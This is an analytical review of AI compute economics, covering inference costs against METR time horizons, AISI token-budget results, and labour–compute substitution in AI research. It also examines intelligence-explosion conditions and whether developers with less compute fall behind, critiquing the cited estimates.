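If developers get longer time horizons mainly by spending more on each task, the horizons on the METR chart may cost more to reach than they are worth. To check this, Ord calculated the hourly cost of AI work in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* by dividing what an AI system spends on a task by the number of hours the task takes a person. He read the costs off another METR chart, which shows how each model's horizon lengthens as it spends more. He didn't use METR's total spending on each model because METR keeps running a model well past the point where it stops improving.

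A human engineer on that chart costs about $120 an hour however long the task is. A model is cheap on short tasks, but each further gain costs more than the last. GPT-5 costs $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much ($240 instead of $10). OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, nearly three times the human rate, and still fails half of them.

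Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at the task length where each was cheapest. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He had data on only a handful of models. METR had also estimated OpenAI's prices from o1's, so OpenAI's models may be several times cheaper than estimated.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that costs can rise either because models do larger tasks or because they use more compute on tasks of the same size. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $5 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $40. The cost has risen eightfold, but so has the cost of hiring a person to do the task. Both models cost about 4 percent as much as a person, so developers could repeat a gain like this many times. If the eight-hour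 task had cost $400, the model would have lost much of its price advantage over people, and developers could not repeat such an increase often.

Greenblatt thinks only the second kind of increase should count as inference scaling. He suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with some exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented numbers to explain the idea, so they aren't evidence for it. Ord's hourly cost is the same measure as Greenblatt's fraction of the human price, so better price data could settle much of their disagreement.

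Epoch AI agrees that new abilities can be expensive but expects the expense to be temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls fivefold to tenfold a year. Costs fall as developers distil larger models into smaller ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on better chips.

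At that rate, the cost of o3 would fall from $350 an hour to below the human cost of $120 an hour within six to eight months. High inference costs would then delay the use of a new ability by less than a year. The decline may slow, since very small models probably can't do complicated work however well they are trained, and distillation makes models look better on benchmarks than they are.

The cost of frontier AI is rising even as the same level of performance gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls remarkably fast, but that much recent progress has been possible only with more expensive models. Total use can also grow faster than efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns of a likely shortage of inference compute, especially for AI agents working on long tasks.

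### Raising the token budget

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have directly measured how much more a model can do with more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), they tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They let models work far longer than evaluators usually do, summarised earlier work when it no longer fitted in the model's memory, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In some runs, they told the model whether each submission was correct.

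The table shows how much the average score rose on five of the benchmarks when the budget exceeded what evaluators normally allow. Some budgets grew far more than others, so the last column, calculated from the other columns, makes the gains comparable.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
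| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets add little in software engineering. That holds for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench is small mostly because its budget rose by barely a third, and all six models were still improving on it when the test ended. The estimated gain of 9 per tenfold increase in budget is very uncertain because it extrapolates far from a small measured gain. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

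The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later changed its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether answers were correct and 9 without it. Someone with a real problem usually can't give that feedback, but in programming and computer security a model can often check its work by running its code. HealthBench provides no such check, which may be why extra tokens hardly helped. Joel Becker describes a similar surprise with open-ended machine-learning tasks in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*. He and his colleagues kept expecting scores to level off as models made more attempts, but the scores never quite did.

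*More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the research, adds a result that bears on Greenblatt's argument. For each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 computer security tasks, the researchers found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. That number grows with the time the task takes a person, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens per hour of human work stays the same.

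This supports Greenblatt's claim that larger tasks simply take more work. But AISI's round numbers rise faster than task length: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but these figures imply about 1,000 times as many. The researchers also counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, while Ord's high prices come from models working near their limits.

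In another AISI result near those limits, the best models' 80% time horizon on security tasks rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold, so the token budget per hour of human work almost tripled. At this rate, ten times the inference compute makes the horizon 4.5 times longer. In Whitfill and colleagues' test, ten times the effective training compute made it only 2.8 times longer, though with older models and different tasks.

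AISI emphasises that newer models gain more from a large budget. The same increase lengthened one somewhat weaker model's horizon from 40 minutes to 4 hours, a sixfold rise compared with sevenfold at the frontier. The frontier's proportional advantage is therefore small, but its gain in hours is much larger, at 12 hours compared with a little over three.

The growth trend also depends on the token budget. Over the past year, it was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

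Even the slower of these trends is very fast, which counts against the idea that recent progress comes mostly from longer answers. With the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, newer models still did much longer tasks than older ones. That is a twentieth of the large budget, but the growth was still about five eighths as much. Older models may not have used their whole budget, so longer answers could still explain part of the growth.

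Ord had said the most important next step was to compare successive generations of reasoning models, and McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison task by task. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks and solved them more consistently on five. On four, they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. These improvements come from training and algorithms, including any extra training compute, and not just from longer answers.

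### Working longer than in training

Inference can replace training compute only if a model makes good use of more tokens than it had in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, Forethought, November 2026) distinguishes models that can do this from models that can't. Suppose a developer trains a model on chains of reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens. The model may improve as its answers grow to 100,000 tokens and then stop, or it may keep improving at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

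A single huge task in training would make this definition unclear, so he sets the boundary at N, the compute per task below which 99 percent of the training compute was spent. He describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier curve predicted. For example, if a model scores 50 percent at N and 60 percent at ten times N, but the curve predicted 70 percent, the slope is 0.5.

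If models can't extrapolate to answers longer than those they trained on, every increase in answer length requires more training first, and the compute needed grows quickly. A million practice attempts at 10¹⁷ FLOP each use 10²³ FLOP, about as much as Llama-Nemotron's reasoning training. A million attempts at 10²¹ FLOP each would use 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's entire training run. If models can extrapolate, a developer could train on short attempts and let users pay for long answers only when a problem is worth it.

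Tillman believes that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not extrapolate in this way and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and computer security. AISI's security results fit this, since scores kept rising at tens of millions of tokens. But they don't show extrapolation, because nobody outside the companies knows how long the models worked on each task in training.

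### Fewer chips or different uses for them

AI progress clearly depends less on pre-training than it used to, as GPT-5 showed. But the evidence suggests that most of this dependence has shifted to compute for reasoning training and inference. Once a developer can't devote a larger share of its training compute to reasoning, it has to enlarge the whole training run to add much more reasoning training. Generating longer answers also takes chips, and customers compete for those same chips.

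If the supply of chips grew more slowly, developers could partly compensate by spending more per task. By AISI's figures, spending 20 times as much would make up for about ten months of progress at the pace of METR's latest update. Developers could repeat such increases only a limited number of times before AI systems cost more than people. Better training methods and the falling price of a given ability would help for longer, because they let a developer do more with the chips it has.

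To measure how much of the recent growth came from better methods and how much from extra compute, a developer could take one pre-trained model, give copies of it 1, 10 and 100 times as much reasoning training, and test each copy at several token budgets. The results would show separately how much reasoning-training compute and inference compute lengthen the time horizon. If more reasoning training helped little at a fixed token budget, Ord would be right about where the gains come from. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown likewise proposed replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute.

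A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested a simpler test that outsiders could run. They would check whether the cost of a task at each new model's time horizon doubles faster than the horizon does. If it does, AI work is getting more expensive relative to human work, and part of the trend can't last. If the cost and the horizon grow at the same rate, developers are paying more only because their models do larger tasks.

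## Whether research can go faster without more compute for experiments

A developer that can't get more chips can still look for better algorithms, but its researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, which also takes chips. If AI systems supply ten times as much research labour while the number of chips for experiments stays the same, progress might speed up a great deal, or most new ideas might have to wait to be tested. METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, given the chips the company expects to get.

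### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. Labour can substitute for compute in AI research to the extent that researchers with more time plan experiments better, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. Labour and compute are complements if every good idea must eventually pass a large-scale test, however carefully researchers have thought it through.

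Economists describe both cases with one formula, the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

F = [(1 − α) × E^ρ + α × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the formula, F is research effort, E is experiment compute and L is labour, all of which start at 1. The weight of labour is α. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 if compute and labour are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E^(1−α) × L^α, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used when they added researchers to their model.

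Suppose that labour has a weight of 0.67 and rises tenfold while experiment compute stays fixed. With the Cobb-Douglas function, research effort rises to

10^0.67 ≈ 4.7

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises only to

1 / (0.33 + 0.67/10) ≈ 2.5

More labour hardly helps after that. As L grows, the term containing it shrinks towards zero, so research effort approaches but can't exceed 1/0.33, or about 3.

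| Elasticity of substitution | 10× labour, weight 0.67 | 1,000× labour, weight 0.67 | 10× labour, weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 6.3 | 530 | 3.2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.7 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A weight of about two thirds for labour fits research in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data that put labour's share of research spending at around 70 percent. AI companies spend more of their money on equipment. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, started from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. That makes compute's share 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research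 costs, they get about 75 percent. They use the average, 0.67, as the weight of compute, which leaves a third for labour. (In a competitive market, a firm's spending on each input should be proportional to what that input contributes.)

In their appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the same 0.67 as the weight of labour. If it is the weight of compute instead, a compute slowdown has a larger effect. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by 47 percent instead of 43. With labour growing fourfold, the cut would be 42 percent instead of 34.

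### Two estimates from the same data

The elasticity of substitution also describes how firms respond to prices. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising firm will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used this relationship to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the rental price of compute.

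In the raw-compute model, only the number of FLOP matters, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is estimated at 2.58. At that value, when the price of compute relative to researchers halves, a firm uses about six times as much compute per researcher (2^2.58). Compute's share of the budget therefore rises as it gets cheaper, as expected when compute is a good substitute for researchers.

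Their near-frontier model counts experiments instead of FLOP:

number of near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute / training compute

A trial run may have to be a certain fraction of the size of the final run to be informative, so trial runs get more expensive as final runs grow. Although FLOP became much cheaper over the decade, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Developers still shifted their spending towards compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without those experiments. In this model σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

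Neither result is solid. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had a single figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute as on training that year. Because the method relies on changes over time, a wrong ratio would not matter if the ratio stayed constant. But a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

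The raw-compute estimate also has problems. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper calls the results of this check qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs complements, although with a standard error of 0.10 the estimate can't be distinguished from 1. The paper also points out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

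### What the elasticity means for runaway progress

Whitfill and Wu also derived the conditions for a software intelligence explosion, assuming that AI systems can fully replace human researchers and the supply of chips stays fixed. In the notation of the proportional model, λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
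|---|---|
| above 1 | λ/β is above 1 |
| exactly 1 | (weight of labour) × λ/β is above 1 |
| below 1 | β is negative |

A negative β means that each discovery makes the next one easier, so a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think an explosion is unlikely if compute and research labor are complements.

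Ho and Whitfill use the middle row as their baseline. Estimates of λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from below 1 to above 1 and are very uncertain. Multiplying them by labour's weight of one third brings the central values below 1. The central estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.95 to about 0.3.

They don't trust these numbers much either. OpenAI benefits from ideas published elsewhere, so its own staff and chips don't account for all the effort behind its progress. The growth model comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters apply it to inputs that might grow a thousandfold. The model also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, although some discoveries have to come before others.

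### Why the bottleneck may be weaker

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) is the best-known case against a strict bottleneck. It responds to an argument from Epoch AI that used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, estimated from American factories. If labour and compute have equal weights, that elasticity implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace of algorithmic progress. Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

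Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could improve every part of the training process, invent better methods and get more out of each experiment, options with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The factory estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

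He also expects the bottleneck to ease over time. A factory that suddenly gains many workers is short of machines until its managers reorganise production, which is why long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in weeks.

History partly supports this view. A commenter on Davidson's post noted that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become the scarce input, and developers would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. Instead, that share grew. Davidson agreed that this is strong evidence against the raw-compute version of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has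 changed far less.

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as its algorithms improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* makes the same point about past progress. If experiments at a fixed level of capability are good enough, research labor and the number of experiments grow together, and the compute bottleneck largely disappears. But if experiments must use frontier-level models, the gain cancels out, because the same improvement also makes the frontier model more capable.

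Davidson thinks near-frontier experiments can't be essential to algorithmic progress. For a decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, leaving room for fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. The argument is weaker for a single company. If OpenAI's final runs took a tenth of its research compute, the rest was enough for about 900 trial runs at 1 percent of full size. The leading developers may never have been short of such experiments. If so, we can't tell from their record how a shortage would affect progress.

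Some evidence also suggests that large experiments matter. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest past gains depended on scale. A researcher limited to small experiments might have discarded the methods behind those gains.

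Davidson estimates that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He says the exact value makes little difference early in an explosion. But by his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if it is −0.2. A hundred-thousandfold increase makes it 316 and 20 times as fast in the same two cases. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

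### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues regard Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive and try to avoid using the elasticity of substitution. They ask instead how much research effort rises when AI models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gaining one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15 percent more efficient. They assume that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort over the long run, so progress accelerates by itself only if each point also raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

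For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since the company launched its first coding agent in early 2025, when the productivity benefit was probably close to zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is well below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

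The 9 percent figure comes from treating a gain in staff productivity as a gain in total research effort. If only labour becomes four times as productive, and its weight is one third, effort rises 1.6-fold with the Cobb-Douglas function and 1.3-fold with σ at 0.5. The gain per point is then 3 percent or 2 percent, respectively, instead of 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues say that research output rises less than productivity on human tasks. They also think the return on each point is increasing, so an early estimate may not hold for long. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say that the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is not overwhelming.

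Experiments suggest that AI agents currently run out of ideas before they run out of compute. In one METR study, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while human labour continued to yield a 1 percent speed-up for roughly every $2,500. The agents' budget covered GPUs as well as tokens, so a lack of experiments probably doesn't explain why they stalled.

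*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a similar result for a research agent given much faster GPUs. An automated reviewer's average score for the agent's papers went from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments. This result is also compatible with compute and research ability being complements, because more compute can't help a researcher who doesn't know what to test. It shows only that research ability was the scarce input for that agent.

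AI labour also uses chips that could run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research compute stops growing, using more of it to run agents leaves less for testing what they propose.

### A company with a tenth of the compute

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong estimated how much a leading AI developer would slow down if it lost 90 percent of its chips. It used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress might unfold as AI systems automate research. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI research agents and final training runs. In the median case, the company takes about six times as long (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8) to get from one capability milestone to the next as it would if its compute stayed frozen at its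 original level.

Most models of this kind multiply all the compute a developer has ever used for training by the efficiency of its newest algorithms. This works poorly for a sudden cut in compute. Dividing the accumulated compute by ten implies that the developer's best AI model immediately becomes less capable, which wouldn't happen. Cutting only future compute slows progress by half or less, because the calculation treats training runs that finished years ago as if they had used the newest algorithms.

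In the LessWrong analysis, a better algorithm increases only the value of compute spent after its discovery:

yearly gain in effective compute = A × (training FLOP per year)

A company that finds an improvement still has to train it into a model, which takes longer with a tenth of the chips. Its rate of progress falls tenfold at first, then partly recovers as better algorithms make the remaining chips more productive.

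The slowdown depends on how much research suffers and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let m be the factor by which research effort falls. A company that advances six times more slowly with a tenth of the chips uses only 6/10 as much training compute between two milestones, so its algorithms must be 10/6, or 1.7, times as efficient as the other company's at the same capability. Finding those extra improvements takes additional time. When both companies have settled into a steady pace,

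slowdown = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If research effort falls fourfold and β is 1, the slowdown is √40, or about 6.3. If β is close to zero, the slowdown is about four, the same as the fall in research effort, and if β is very large, it approaches the full factor of ten.

The sixfold slowdown assumes that experiment compute matters a great deal. The AI Futures Model takes the effect of experiment compute from a poll of AI researchers, and in the simulated period of rapid progress, a shortage of it strongly holds back research. If labour could replace experiments completely (m = 1, with β still at 1), the formula implies that the company would be √10, or about 3.2, times slower, because it would still have to train its models on a tenth of the chips.

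The model represents AI development as one endless training run. Real developers sometimes start from scratch, for example to use a new architecture, and would then have to repeat all the earlier training with fewer chips. The analysis therefore suggests that a real tenfold cut would probably cause a somewhat longer delay than in the model.

### An experiment that could decide it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each team discovers. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well. This matters because one has to compare four kinds of team: ordinary teams, teams with ten times the labour, teams with ten times the compute, and teams with ten times both. With compute's weight at two thirds, the CES formula predicts these gains in research effort:

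| Elasticity of substitution | 10× labour | 10× compute | The two gains multiplied | 10× both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 10 |

Teams with more of both labour and compute do much better than expected from the separate gains if the two are complements, and worse than expected if they are substitutes. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct weights.

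Such an experiment would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap but nearly useless for this purpose, because the three elasticities in the table predict gains of 1.30, 1.26 and 1.20 from doubling labour, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell them apart.

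*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments. Each system gets 40 hours on one H100 chip and decides which experiments a separate coding agent should run. The test therefore compares better and worse researchers at the same compute budget. Repeating it with 4 and 400 hours would show whether better researchers can make up for running fewer experiments.

Developers could also use their spending records to test whether AI labour can substitute for experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute's share of research spending, and separating the compute that runs AI systems from the compute that trains models. As AI labour gets cheaper, experiments' share of spending should rise if AI labour and experiments are complements, and fall if they are substitutes.

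None of these tests would show whether experiments have to grow with the final training run. A developer could test this by giving some teams enough compute for trial runs at a tenth of full size and others only enough for runs at a thousandth, then using each team's best methods in a full-size run. If the methods from the smaller runs worked about as well, the near-frontier version of the bottleneck claim would be wrong. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few companies have enough compute to run tests at full scale.

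## Whether developers with less compute fall behind

Compute and algorithms have improved together, so trends over time can't clearly show how much each contributed to AI progress. Comparing developers at the same point in time partly avoids this problem, because some have many times more compute than others. If capability depends mainly on training compute, developers with little of it should stay far behind.

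### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and calculated training compute with the 6 × N × D rule. Apart from a constant, the equation they fitted is

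ln(y / (1 − y)) = 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which has no upper limit. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. The period term represents methods that all developers share, and the developer term represents whatever one company does better than others (its "secret sauce"). The remainder is specific to the individual model.

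Dividing a term by 0.79 converts it to orders of magnitude of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between 2023 and late 2024, so shared methods became 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as efficient. That is roughly a 3.5-fold gain per year, in line with the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. Oddly, the whole gain had appeared by the first half of 2024.

Microsoft and Nvidia get about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers do, while DeepSeek gets only 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI range from 9 to 13 times, but the standard errors are so large that these companies could have no advantage.

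The gaps between models from the same company are almost as large. After allowing for release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficiently on questions from mathematics competitions. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning may explain these gaps. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores, the developer for 14 percent, and factors specific to the individual model for 47 percent.

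Compute matters much more for the best models. The top model of the first period was Llama 2 70B, with 30.2 percent, and the top model of the last was GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the first model's performance to compute and 88 percent of the second's. Those are shares of the whole score, so they depend on where one starts counting. (The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny training run.) The improvement from one model to the other is easier to interpret:

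| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed, and GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicts. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to ever more compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

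### How much compute did those models use?

The frontier result depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took the model's size from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates for undisclosed models, and arrived at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI gave 3.8 × 10²⁶ in May 2026, about a tenth as much, and another of its lists gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵. Compute accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5 points with the May figure and 1.5 with the lowest, if each tenfold increase still adds 0.79 points.

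Because these estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent, and compute was again the largest contributor. But they estimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 3.3 × 10²⁴. They probably counted all 671 billion of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so counting them all would make the estimate 18 times too high.

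By Epoch AI's figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That difference explains 0.5 of the 1.8 gain in log-odds, or about a quarter. So the check that should have supported the main result is evidence against it, at least for a developer that was following the leaders. Correcting the compute figure to match Epoch AI's would also raise DeepSeek's efficiency estimate, which is the lowest among the ten large developers.

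Extra compute also brings smaller gains for larger models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models of major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 for the smaller models. If we use 0.47 and Epoch AI's May figure for GPT-4.5, compute accounts for about half of the improvement since Llama 2 70B. It was probably still the largest single cause, but the abstract's "80 to 90 percent" looks too high.

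The sample also excludes reasoning models, because their inference compute is unknown. Adding the ten reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues left out made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, although scale remained the main driver. GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, was released after their data ends.

### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She credits much of recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, distillation and letting models look up documents. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and that many forecasts of models' future abilities rest on very few data points.

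Her best-known evidence is a list of small models that outperform much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) repeats two of them: Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters.

Parameters are not compute, however. Llama 3 8B has 1/22 as many parameters as Falcon 180B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion:

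Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The smaller model therefore used about a fifth of the compute. Llama 3 came out seven months after Falcon 180B, and a fivefold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 15-fold a year, close to the median estimate of catch-up progress. But the reduction in compute is much smaller than the 22-fold difference in size, because Meta trained its model on more than four times as many tokens.

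BLOOM is even easier to match because its developers trained it on only about 2 tokens per parameter, a tenth of the compute-optimal ratio. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens would use as much compute as training BLOOM did.

Developers in general have moved towards smaller models trained for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per parameter in such models have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as Llama 2 70B but took almost ten times the compute to train, an increase that parameter counts don't show.

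Hooker's broader point still holds after this correction, because a 41-fold spread within single companies means that training compute poorly predicts how good any one model will be. But her examples compare new models with old ones, so they are evidence about catching up, not about whether a developer with little compute can reach a new level first.

### A model in which the gap closes

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts the opposite outcome in the long run. Thompson also worked on the 809-model comparison. The paper compares a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts with the same budget but multiplies it 3.6-fold each year. For both developers, chips get 1.4 times cheaper and algorithms 2.8 times better each year.

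The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. With a scaling law in which the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155), the difference in loss after t years is

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The leader pulls ahead at first, but it soon has little reducible loss left, while the developer with less compute still has plenty and keeps improving. The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its spending.

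A developer can be ahead in time horizon as well as in loss. The last column of the table shows how many times longer the leader's time horizon would be, under the same assumptions and with Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454.

| Years | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 320 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 100,000 |

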